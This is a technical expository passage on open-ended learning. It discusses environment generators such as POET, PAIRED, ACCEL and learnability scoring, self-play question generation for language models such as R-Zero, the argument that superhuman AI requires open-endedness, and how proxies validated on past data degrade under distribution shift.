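The first version of POET could combine its few kinds of obstacle in many ways, but it could not produce new kinds. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle sizes with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Evolution can keep adding nodes to this network, which in theory allows a landscape of any shape.

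The original POET measured novelty by comparing numbers such as stump heights and gap widths, which the new landscapes did not have. The replacement measure compares courses by how they rank the walkers. POET runs every current and archived walker on a course, treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, and converts the results into ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks. POET then computes a course's novelty from its distances to its five nearest neighbours, as novelty search does.

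Suppose three walkers rank −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on flat ground. A gentle slope that leaves them in the same order is at distance 0 from flat ground, so it adds no novelty, however different it looks. A course with tall stumps might favour the walker that wastes energy by holding one leg up, and reverse the order to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Its distance from flat ground would be √2 (about 1.4). The measure registers a difference between courses only if it changes the ranking of the walkers that exist at the time, so two very different courses on which every walker fails outright would be at distance 0 from each other.

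Wang and colleagues first tested the new measure on the old obstacles, stumps and gaps. With it, POET produced courses as varied and difficult as with the hand-designed measure, but needed about 82% more computation. They then used the new measure for the new landscapes, where they could not repeat the comparison because no hand-designed measure existed.

Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure of progress called ANNECS. It counts the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers produced so far and that POET later solved. The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET, but in Enhanced POET it was still rising when the experiment ended at 60,000, though a little more slowly from about 30,000 onwards. They attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn, and expect the count to stop rising eventually because a walker can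 only cross so many kinds of ground.

They regard the early plateau as support for ANNECS, since they had expected a limited set of obstacles to run out. But ANNECS uses the same kind of test for "too hard" and "too easy" as the generator, so a fault in that test would distort both the choice of courses and the measure of progress.

### Regret and PAIRED

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, looked for a way to choose tasks without hand-set thresholds. The designer leaves some of an environment's parameters free, such as the positions of the walls in a grid, and an algorithm sets them. Random settings seldom produce anything like a maze. Another approach trains a second program, the adversary, to minimize the agent's reward, but the adversary can do this by walling off the goal, and then the agent learns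 nothing.

Their alternative is to maximize regret, the gap between what the agent achieved in an environment and the best that anyone could have achieved there:

regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ is the environment, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and π* is the best possible policy for that environment. U is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the goal is walled off, both terms are zero, so the regret is zero. It is also zero if the agent already does as well as possible. The regret is large only where the agent fails but could have succeeded.

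However, computing regret exactly requires the best policy for every environment the generator proposes. Training is meant to find good policies, so they aren't available in advance and regret must be estimated. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, does this with a second learning agent called the antagonist. In each round, the generator builds an environment and both agents attempt it several times. The estimate is the antagonist's best result minus the main agent's average. The generator and the antagonist train to raise this number, and the main agent trains to lower it.

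Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 point. If the antagonist reaches it at least once and the main agent reaches it in two of ten attempts, the estimated regret is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If neither ever reaches it, the estimate is 0. That is correct if the goal is walled off, but if the maze is solvable and just too difficult for both agents, the true regret is 1. The antagonist's skill therefore affects which tasks look promising.

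Dennis and colleagues prove that if success and failure are clearly separated, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then the policy with the smallest worst-case regret does too. The proof concerns true regret. They also report that their trained agents did better on new, hand-designed environments than agents trained by the older methods. That result is evidence for the whole procedure, and only indirectly for the estimate of regret that steers it.

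### Prioritized replay and ACCEL

Later methods drop the trained adversary. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, prioritized level replay. It generates random levels (particular environments), tries the agent on them, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. It then trains the agent on stored levels, chosen by their scores and how long ago it last used them. In a variant called robust replay, the agent learns only from stored levels, and its attempts on new random levels are used only to score them.

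ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds mutation by altering levels that scored highly and storing the altered versions that also score well. Like POET, it can therefore build complicated levels through small changes. It differs from POET in training a single general agent instead of a population of specialists, and in selecting levels by estimated regret instead of a score band.

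Without an antagonist, these methods must estimate regret from the agent itself. Many learning agents include a value function, V, which predicts at each time step how much reward remains. One common estimate, MaxMC, subtracts V at each time step from the highest return the agent has obtained on the level, then averages the differences. The other, positive value loss, averages how far results exceeded the agent's predictions and counts shortfalls as zero. If V is wrong on a level, the regret estimate for that level is therefore wrong too.

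### What the estimates tracked

In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues compared both estimates with what they were supposed to find. They used a simulated robot that has to drive to a goal using only laser-scanner distance readings, its own speed and the direction of the goal. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those that an agent trained by prioritized replay never solved to those it always solved.

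MaxMC did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded on it. Positive value loss was weakly related to learning potential, but so noisy that levels the agent had mastered often scored as high as useful ones. Agents trained by these methods therefore spent much of their time practising what they could already do.

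Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function was at fault, because an agent that sees so little of its surroundings cannot accurately predict how well it will do. As a simplified example, suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 point and the agent predicts 0.6 on every level because all levels look alike from the start. MaxMC then gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to any level the agent has ever solved, whether it succeeds there half the time or every time, and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 to a level it has never solved. The score here depends only on whether the agent has ever succeeded, so levels where it has the least left to learn score as high as any others.

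Regret itself did well when they could compute it. They restricted one method to solvable levels and scored each level by 1 − p, where p is the fraction of attempts in which the agent succeeds. This worked about as well as their own best method. The same score performed poorly when they included unsolvable levels, because it gives an impossible level the maximum score of 1. They also cite a 2024 paper by Beukman and others, which found that even true regret does not always indicate what an agent can learn, since an agent may be unable to reduce its regret on some levels.

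Their own method scores a level by its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent solves the level. One reason for this formula is that p is the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room it has to improve. The score peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. It is also the variance of the agent's result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so it is highest where the agent is most inconsistent.

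By default, the method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of the training levels from these and half at random. It repeats this selection as training continues. Rutherford and colleagues ran each trained agent on 10,000 new solvable levels and picked out those where it did worst. They then measured its success on those levels with new attempts, because some might have been picked only through bad luck. On these worst cases, their method did better than prioritized replay, and better than ACCEL where they compared the two. In the single-robot task, the methods performed similarly when averaged over all levels.

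This success rate is easier to trust than a prediction, because the program measures it afresh on each new level and can check whether the robot reached the goal. The score applies only to tasks with a definite success or failure, though, and a success rate near one half doesn't show that a skill is worth having. Random generation also limits the method, because in a vast space of environments it may hardly ever produce a valid one, as Rutherford and colleagues point out.

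### Tasks for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to language models. One model writes questions, and another copy of it, or the same model in a second role, learns to answer them. (Some generators also use a language model's sense of what is interesting, which a later section covers.)

*Absolute Zero* (2025) has a model invent coding tasks and then solve them, with no outside examples. It runs code to check that each task is valid and each answer is right. For instance, if the task is to predict what a short program prints, running the program gives the correct answer. The generator is meant to produce tasks the solver can learn from, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) summarizes the lesson as a need for tasks that are neither trivial nor unsolvable. The difficulty signal is again a proxy, but checking the answers doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

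Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a method for questions that no program can check. They start two models from the same base, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times. Its most frequent answer serves as the correct one, called the pseudo-label, and p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match it. The Challenger's reward is

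1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions in one batch. The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree with the pseudo-label, and 0.2 when nine out of ten do.

After training the Challenger, R-Zero generates 8,000 questions and keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. The Solver trains on these questions and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the pseudo-label. The cycle then repeats with the improved Solver.

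Huang and colleagues base R-Zero's reward on the same reasoning as the learnability score, and both peak when the measured rate is one half. The learnability score used p, the rate at which the driving robot reached the goal, whereas R-Zero uses p̂, the rate at which the Solver's answers agree with one another.

Suppose a badly worded question has two readings with different answers, and the Solver picks one at random each time. No answer is correct, and there is nothing to learn. On average, the more common answer will appear about 6.2 times in ten, which gives the Challenger a reward of about 0.75 before any penalty. The question will also pass the three-to-seven filter 89% of the time. A clear question that the Solver gets right nine times out of ten gives a reward of 0.2, and the filter removes it.

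Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also controls quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. The filter does remove a question that gets ten different answers. When they ran R-Zero without it, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.15 to 26.69, which fits their explanation. But the filter cannot separate an ambiguous question with two readings from a good question of medium difficulty, because both can split the answers in the same way.

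### How R-Zero's labels changed

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels after each of the first three rounds of training a 4-billion-parameter Solver. They sampled 200 questions per round and treated answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, as correct. The pseudo-labels were right for 79% of the questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

The paper attributes the decline in agreement with GPT-4o to harder questions. The first-round Solver, held fixed, correctly answered 59% of the first-round questions but only 47% of the third-round questions. This fits growing difficulty, but agreement would also have dropped if the Challenger had begun to write more ambiguous questions.

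In a further check that used Gemini as the reference, label accuracy for the same model size fell from 71.0% in the first round to 56.2%, 48.8% and 42.2% in the next three. Both checks show a decline, but they differ by about 14 points in the third round. Both also used another language model as the reference, and nobody had measured how often the reference models were wrong on newly invented questions.

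The Solver's average score on existing mathematics tests nevertheless rose for three rounds, from 42.6 before training to 49.1, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The Challenger's reward therefore produced useful training for a while, even when about half the labels were wrong, judged by Gemini's answers.

Huang and colleagues doubt that falling label accuracy is the main cause of the later decline. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, whereas the larger model was still improving at 48.8%. They suggest that training on self-generated data may itself damage a model by reducing its variety or reinforcing its biases. Their figures show that models don't all start to get worse at the same level of accuracy, but label errors could still be the cause, because a small model may tolerate fewer of them. The small model's label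 accuracy also dropped to 53.4% in the same round that its performance began to fall.

Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Its label accuracy fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third, and its test scores declined from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Other sources of the right answer

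Several successors keep the majority vote. *Agent0* adds tools that the models can use while they reason. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Agent0 rewards its question writer for the solver's uncertainty and for tool calls, and takes its labels from a vote. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train the question writer, but still combines the solver's responses into a label. With either change, a vote on an unclear question can still look like a vote on a difficult one.

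Other systems use a verifier. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) starts from a fixed collection of mathematical problems. For each one the solver has not yet solved, a second model writes a related but simpler problem, and the compiler of Lean 4, a language for formal proofs, checks the solutions. The compiler can reject a false proof, but it does not check whether the simpler problem helps with the original. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-generated training to models that work with images. One model proposes a visual concept and questions about it, another writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the questions. Running the code shows that it draws something, but not that the picture fits the question.

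*J-Zero* (2026) scores answers with a third model, the Judge. The question writer's main reward is 1 minus the Judge's average score, with further terms for variety and validity. Unlike p(1 − p), this reward is highest when the solver fails completely. Like the adversary that walls off the goal, the question writer could therefore earn a high reward with impossible tasks, so the validity term has to exclude questions without a good answer. A question also earns the same reward as a hard one if the Judge wrongly gives good answers low scores.

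*Learning What to Practice* describes a new attempt to estimate regret, a system called SPADE that compares the solver's results on a task with and without a hint. Like PAIRED's antagonist, the hint shows whether success is possible. The solver fails an impossible task either way, so the task scores zero. But the estimate depends on the quality of the hint, because one that gives the answer away could make even a useless task look promising.

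*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* acknowledges that any learned proxy used as a reward is vulnerable to Goodhart effects, and it updates its proxy as the generator changes.

Some researchers bring in outside material instead. SPICE takes both questions and reference answers from documents, which gives the question writer information that the solver lacks. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce invented facts. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) presents R-Few, which shows the question writer a few human-labelled examples and also trains the solver on them. The paper reports a 3-point gain over R-Zero with an 8-billion-parameter model, and gives drifting concepts and shrinking variety as reasons unguided systems fail.

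*INFUSER* (2026) ties the generator to outside material most directly. It rewards the generator for questions that improve the solver's performance on a chosen target distribution of problems. The solver never trains on the target problems, and the generator can start with easier questions when those problems are too hard to learn from. The reward is therefore based on measured improvement rather than a guess about learnability. However, a question that taught the solver a skill unrelated to the target problems would earn no reward, so the method doesn't encourage exploration beyond what those problems require.

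## The argument that superhuman AI needs open-endedness

The generators described above are meant to train agents that do better on new tasks. Hughes and colleagues go further in a 2024 position paper from Google DeepMind, arguing that open-endedness is an essential property of any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They also argue that the foundation models of the time lacked it and that larger datasets alone were unlikely to provide it.

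The argument depends on their formal definition of open-endedness, which other researchers have since used. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts it, describing it as well suited to machine learning but noting that it makes open-endedness subjective. *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a way to train agents to work with unfamiliar partners, argues that its own method satisfies the definition.

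### Novelty and learnability

A system produces a series of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and an observer tries to predict them. At time t, the observer has a statistical model based on the artifacts so far. The loss ℓ(t, T) is that model's error in predicting a later artifact, number T. The system is open-ended for this observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

Novelty means that for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with

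E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E is the average over any randomness in the artifacts. If the observer stops learning at time t, then whichever later artifact we pick, a less predictable one will eventually follow.

Learnability means that for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, an observer who has seen more of the history can predict any given later artifact better.

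Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still, so the papers are novel to the student. They are also learnable if reading the earlier ones helps the student predict the later ones.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. One displays uniform random noise. Once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed, there is nothing left to discover. Strictly, this television is never novel, because a model frozen at any moment has the same average error on every later frame. The other television also displays noise, but somebody keeps switching it to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier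 distributions don't help predict the next one, so the system is not learnable. A designer who rewarded unpredictability alone might therefore end up with a machine that produces noise.

In place of a criterion for interest, the definition uses the observer's loss function to determine which features of an artifact matter, much as the student ignores a paper's font and pays attention to its method. The observer must choose the loss function without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could declare any system open-ended by ignoring its artifacts and inventing better ones.

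### A predictor that stops learning

Under the novelty condition, a frozen model's predictions keep getting worse. The definition does not imply that every fixed evaluator must eventually become useless in an open-ended search.

For one thing, the loss may approach a ceiling. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) mentions an agent that aims for higher and higher speeds, approaching the highest it can reach. Suppose its speed at step n is 10 − 1/n, and an observer predicts that all later speeds will equal the last one seen. If the observer stops learning at step 1, when the speed is 9, the error will be 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. It will keep rising but never reach 1. If the observer stops at step 10 instead, the error will stay below 0.1.

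This sequence meets both conditions, so it counts as open-ended for this observer, even though the speed never reaches 10. An observer who had worked out the formula would find no novelty in it.

Learnability also doesn't guarantee that an observer who keeps learning will keep up with the newest artifacts. Suppose the same observer sees the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, ... Seeing more of the sequence always reduces its error on any given later number, as learnability requires. But its error on the next number grows, from 7 after three numbers to 21 after ten.

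The observer in the definition also differs from a proxy, because it predicts an artifact before seeing it, whereas a proxy scores an artifact that already exists. A mathematician may be unable to predict which theorem a program will prove next, but a proof checker can still tell whether the proof is valid. Conversely, an engineer may correctly predict the shape of the next robot but use a simulator that miscalculates its speed. The definition therefore implies that artifacts will keep appearing that a frozen model could not have predicted, but whether a frozen score is wrong on those artifacts depends on how the score works.

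### Different observers of the same system

Since the definition refers to an observer, the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could not learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them novel and learnable. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject might find nothing new.

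The argument's main real example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which improved by playing against itself. The artifacts are the successive policies it produced during training. These policies made moves that professional players would rarely make, and won. People could improve by studying its play, but later policies still beat them, so AlphaGo was both novel and learnable for experts.

An oracle that already knew the best way to play Go would never be surprised by AlphaZero, a related program. An average player would find AlphaZero novel earlier in its training than an expert would, but would eventually stop being able to learn from its unusual style. The paper adds that novelty and learnability do not guarantee that a system has explored its whole problem, and cites the simple strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero, which a later section describes.

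Whether something is open-ended for a person also depends on their memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a sensible order may find them novel and learnable for a long time. Eventually, though, the reader starts forgetting earlier articles, and an article on the chain rule is harder to follow for someone who has forgotten what a derivative is. Wikipedia then stops being open-ended for this reader, even though it hasn't changed.

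*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) discusses a more extreme case, in which a short, fixed program computes each new state from the last one and some pseudo-random numbers. The states may look endlessly novel to an observer inside the process, but anyone with the program could reproduce them all. The paper argues that a program that simply lists every possible branch is not an open-ended intelligence, because such a program never rejects anything.

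Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness can and should be quantified, even though it depends on the observer. They disagree on this with Stepney and Hickinbotham, whom they associate with the worry that this dependence may rule out objective claims. Their reply is that once we fix an observer, the claim that a system is open-ended becomes testable, for instance by measuring how well people predict the system's next products. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weighs every computable explanation of the data. However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and the paper classifies its own examples by argument, without measuring anyone's predictions.

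### How long open-endedness lasts

Any real observer watches for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them however long the observer watches.

They use AdA as their example of a finite horizon, saying that the agent's novelty began to level off after about a month. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how it was built and trained. The terrain, goals and rules of its simulated world vary. For example, a rule may replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when they come near each other. AdA's developers drew a pool of 25 billion tasks from more than 10⁴⁰ possible ones. Training took about five weeks. A smaller "teacher" network, which guided AdA at first, trained for one week, and AdA itself trained for four.

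That paper only partly supports the claim of a plateau. It measured AdA's scores on test tasks, not how well a person could predict AdA's new abilities. It says AdA "had not reached convergence" at the end of training, though progress had slowed for all the models in a separate set of experiments on model size. As the example of the speeds shows, progress can slow down indefinitely without violating the novelty condition, so the one-month horizon is a judgement about when further novelty became too slight to matter. Hughes and colleagues go further and say that with ten times the computing power, AdA would almost certainly not be open-ended.

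The experiments give some support to their explanation that the task space and the agent's network were too limited. Larger networks scored higher, and networks of the same size scored higher when trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million. Larger networks also seemed to help less when every task took place in a single empty room, but the two sets of agents in that comparison had also learned from different teachers. These results suggest that a richer world and a larger agent could extend the horizon, but not that they could remove it.

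POET has a different limit. Hughes and colleagues expect it to plateau once its walkers can cross every course its terrain encoding can describe. Enhanced POET has a freer encoding, so the walker's body is more likely to be the limit. AlphaGo must also stop improving eventually, because Go has a best strategy. So none of the paper's three main examples is likely to be infinitely open-ended.

While a search is running, it is hard to tell whether a plateau is permanent. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies a related problem in an abstract setting, where learning means finding ever shorter descriptions of some data. It proves that the chance of another advance falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and its experiments with three simple computing systems matched this result. If real searches behave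 similarly, a long plateau is a good reason to expect no more progress, but a late breakthrough remains possible.

### Rival definitions

Sigaud and colleagues counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022 and found that very few tried to define it. They propose a simpler definition, in which an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something the observer regards as new. Such a process must therefore produce an unlimited number of distinct things.

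They admit that this includes trivial cases, such as counting upwards forever. One remedy is an observer who requires "substantially new" products. Another is to require new kinds of goal as well as new goals of the same kind, although they note that even the new kinds could be trivial.

Hughes and colleagues say their definition is more precise because it equates "new" with "unpredictable to the observer's current model," which rules out television noise. It also rules out a counting sequence once the observer has noticed the pattern. But the example of the speeds shows that some dull sequences still qualify if the observer's model is crude enough.

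In 2014, Soros and Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution, which Hughes and colleagues summarize. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion to reproduce, evolution must create new ways of meeting it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and the way the system represents them must not limit how complex they can become. These are requirements for the system itself, so a designer can use them without choosing an observer, and could have used the fourth to identify POET's limit in advance.

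However, a list of conditions may admit systems it was not meant to include. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, discusses a simple evolving system that Hintze presented as meeting every requirement yet proposed. Hintze concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor agrees that those terms need precise definitions, but insists that open-endedness is worth studying in its own right.

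The difficulty of measuring new kinds of thing, described earlier, also affects definitions of open-endedness. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, objects that most such definitions make researchers choose in advance what to measure. The definition of Hughes and colleagues also does this, since the observer must choose the loss function beforehand. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) instead calls a process open-ended for a person if it keeps adding propositions that were not previously among those the person held possible, so that the person has to revise their theories.

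*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* raises a more direct objection. An agent could keep generating behaviour that is novel and learnable without becoming any better at anything. The paper instead asks how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward, ρ:

B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward is at least ρ

θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A is the agent's action, and I(θ; A) measures how much information A carries about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards for which the time average of I(θ; A) grows at least linearly.

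For example, an environment where an agent chooses among 1,000 levers is not open-ended, because the agent never needs more than about ten bits of information to pick a good one, however large the rewards are. The paper's example of an open-ended environment is in effect an endless row of switches. Turning on a switch adds an unknown amount to the reward, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16% of the switches help, and the agent has to learn which ones. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches will eventually run out of useful things to learn, while one that gradually considers more can keep learning.

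The environment remains open-ended even if the reward is only success or failure and a better choice of switches makes success more likely. The success rate cannot exceed 100%, but each step towards it requires more knowledge, so learning can continue without limit.

This definition answers the objection about improvement, but it requires a reward, and designers of open-ended searches often don't have one they trust. If the reward is a proxy, an agent could satisfy the definition by learning more and more about how to raise the proxy. The definition also applies only to simple problems in which the agent's actions do not change its environment.

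### Must a superhuman AI keep discovering?

Hughes and colleagues begin their argument with human progress. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an ASI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks would need the same ability.

Whether this follows depends on the tasks. A system could outperform everyone at translation, medical diagnosis and many other fixed tasks without discovering anything new. The paper's appendix similarly concedes that if an algorithm for automatically building general AI had the goal of passing the Turing test, it would not need to produce any more novelty after passing it.

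If the tasks include scientific research in every field, an ASI must make discoveries that people would not have made. This makes the premise much more convincing, but mainly because the definition of ASI already includes open-ended discovery. It also doesn't show that the discoveries must continue forever. An ASI that kept making them for several centuries would outperform human scientists for that time.

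### Can fixed data be enough?

The next premise is that foundation models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended. As with the first television, an observer who has fully learned the distribution of the data will find nothing new in it. But no human can learn everything in a large model's training data, so the model's output could stay novel to a person for a very long time. Hughes and colleagues accept this and attribute it to the limits of human memory. They argue that the models' weaknesses become clear on narrower tasks such as planning, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence about later models.

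They also consider two complications, both of which leave room for a larger system to be open-ended even if the model inside it is not. Developers retrain models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions with people, so the data are not really fixed. A model's output also depends on its prompt, so a system could in principle keep feeding the model new combinations of ideas and check the results by some external means.

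The paper then predicts that progress from scaling up models on passively collected data "will soon plateau". It cites an estimate that high-quality text and images may soon run out. The continued rise in AI capabilities through 2025 and 2026 does not refute this prediction, because developers combined larger models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The gains therefore can't show how far passive data alone would have taken the models.

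They do not confirm the paper's alternative either, because reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems is not open-ended. A fair test would compare models that differ only in how much passive data they learned from and in the model size needed to use that data.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that one could in principle collect everything an ASI had ever learned from into a single dataset and train another model on it, but they argue that nobody could assemble that dataset efficiently beforehand. This is because open-ended discovery depends on responding to what one has already found, and people seldom record in full how ideas and inventions develop. Their model for gathering the data along the way is the scientific method, with its cycle of hypotheses and experiments. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how efficient either approach would be.

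The proposed route also relies on foundation models to predict what people will find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber agree that this approach has worked in practice but question how far it will extend. An AI system may not learn most from what a person would want to learn next, and it is unclear whether a language model can identify a promising direction in an area where people have no intuitions.

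### When people can no longer follow

Hughes and colleagues conclude that progress towards ASI requires systems that are open-ended for a human observer. They concede that people may stop understanding a system's artifacts as these become more complex. The system would then no longer be learnable, and therefore no longer open-ended, for people. An ASI with a better memory might still be open-ended with itself as the observer.

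This concession weakens the claim of necessity. A system could become more capable while ceasing to be open-ended for people, so superhuman ability can't require open-endedness for people. Such open-endedness is better understood as a requirement for superhuman AI that people can learn from and direct. The paper makes this point when it argues that any open-ended system worth building should help its human observers keep up.

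The same limit applies to anyone who checks a proxy against the target by examining new artifacts. If they no longer understand what the search produces, more samples will not help unless they also have a way to judge those samples.

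## Why a proxy validated on past data loses its warrant

Even when people still understand what a search produces, they have usually checked their proxy only on earlier artifacts. Statisticians have studied how far such a check can be trusted once the cases change. They mostly considered accidental changes, such as when a spam filter is used on a new user's email, but their results also apply to a search that changes the cases on purpose.

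### Validation error is an average

Suppose engineers compare a simulator's speeds with those of real robots. The simulator is off by 0.1 metres per second for short robots and by 2 for tall ones. If 99% of the robots they test are short, the average error is about 0.12. If 90% of the robots a search then produces are tall, the average error rises to 1.81, even though neither the simulator nor any robot's real speed has changed.

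In symbols, let x be an artifact, U(x) its value on the target and V(x) its proxy score. The mean squared error over a distribution P is

err(P) = average of (V(x) − U(x))² over artifacts x drawn from P

Validation estimates err(P), where P is the validation distribution, but the user of the proxy needs err(Q), where Q is the search distribution. Covariate shift is a change from P to Q that leaves U(x) the same for every input x (statisticians call an input a "covariate"). *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studied it for cases such as sample surveys, where the people observed are not a fair sample of the population.

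This is the easy case, because it assumes that nothing about any single artifact changes. That assumption is reasonable if x describes the artifact completely. It may fail if x is only a behaviour descriptor, since two maze robots that stop at the same spot can differ in ways that matter. It also fails for the usefulness of a training task, which changes as the agent learns.

### Reweighting the old cases

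If the engineers know how the mix has changed, they can correct for it without testing any more robots. Importance weighting multiplies each old case by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one:

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Each short robot gets a weight of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1, and each tall one gets 0.9/0.01, or 90. The weighted average of the old errors is 1.81, which is the correct average error for the new mix.

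Shimodaira showed that, given enough data, the same ratio is the best weight for fitting a model that has the wrong form, such as a straight line for a curved relation. The weights make the line follow the part of the curve where the new cases lie.

The method works only if the old data include every kind of case that occurs in the new data. If the engineers had tested no tall robots, the weight for a tall robot would be 0.9/0, and no calculation on short robots could replace the missing tests. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps as typical of many high-dimensional machine learning problems. Even if ten of 1,000 tested robots were tall, the estimate would depend almost entirely on those ten.

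### A worked illustration

In an invented example, the target is U = x − 0.1x², the proxy is V = x, and x is normally distributed among the validation cases with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between V and U is 0.99 and the mean squared error is 0.03, so most people would accept the proxy.

The proxy's error on an artifact is 0.1x². If the mean of the search distribution moves to m and the variance stays at 1, the mean square of that error is 0.01(m⁴ + 6m² + 3). The slope of U at x = m is 1 − 0.2m, which is positive when m is below 5, zero at 5 and negative above it.

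| Search mean m | Correlation of V with U | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.78 |
| 10 | −0.99 | 106 |

At m = 10, the proxy ranks artifacts almost exactly backwards. The average proxy score has risen from 0 to 10, while the average true value is still −0.1.

By m = 3 the squared error has grown 46-fold, but the correlation is still 0.94. A search that uses the proxy only to rank candidates would therefore be little affected, but someone who read the scores as estimates of true value would already be making large mistakes.

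### What 10,000 old checks are worth

Suppose the designer has checked 10,000 cases from the original distribution and wants to reweight them. The weight of an old case at x is exp(mx − m²/2). For m = 5, the weight is about 0.000004 at x = 0, 12 at x = 3, and 268,000 at x = 5. But only about one validation case in 3.5 million lies at 5 or above, so the sample almost certainly contains none.

Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative. For n old cases it is about n/ρ, where ρ is the average squared weight over the validation distribution. *Importance Sampling* (2015) interprets 1/ρ as the proportion of the sample that effectively counts. In the robot example ρ is about 81, so 1,000 tests are about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and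 Wang, 2020) gives a formula that yields ρ = exp(m²) for two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means are m apart. The effective size of the 10,000 checks is then about 3,700 at m = 1, 183 at m = 2 and 1 at m = 3.

The last figure somewhat understates the information in the sample, since about 13 of the 10,000 cases would lie above 3 and carry some information. Because ρ depends on squared weights, a few very large ones dominate it. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight over the new distribution. They show that, under fairly general conditions, a sample of about exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation.

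In the illustration, the KL divergence is m²/2, so the required sample size is about 90 at m = 3, 270,000 at m = 5 and 5 × 10²¹ at m = 10. By this measure, the search can go only a little further than ρ allows.

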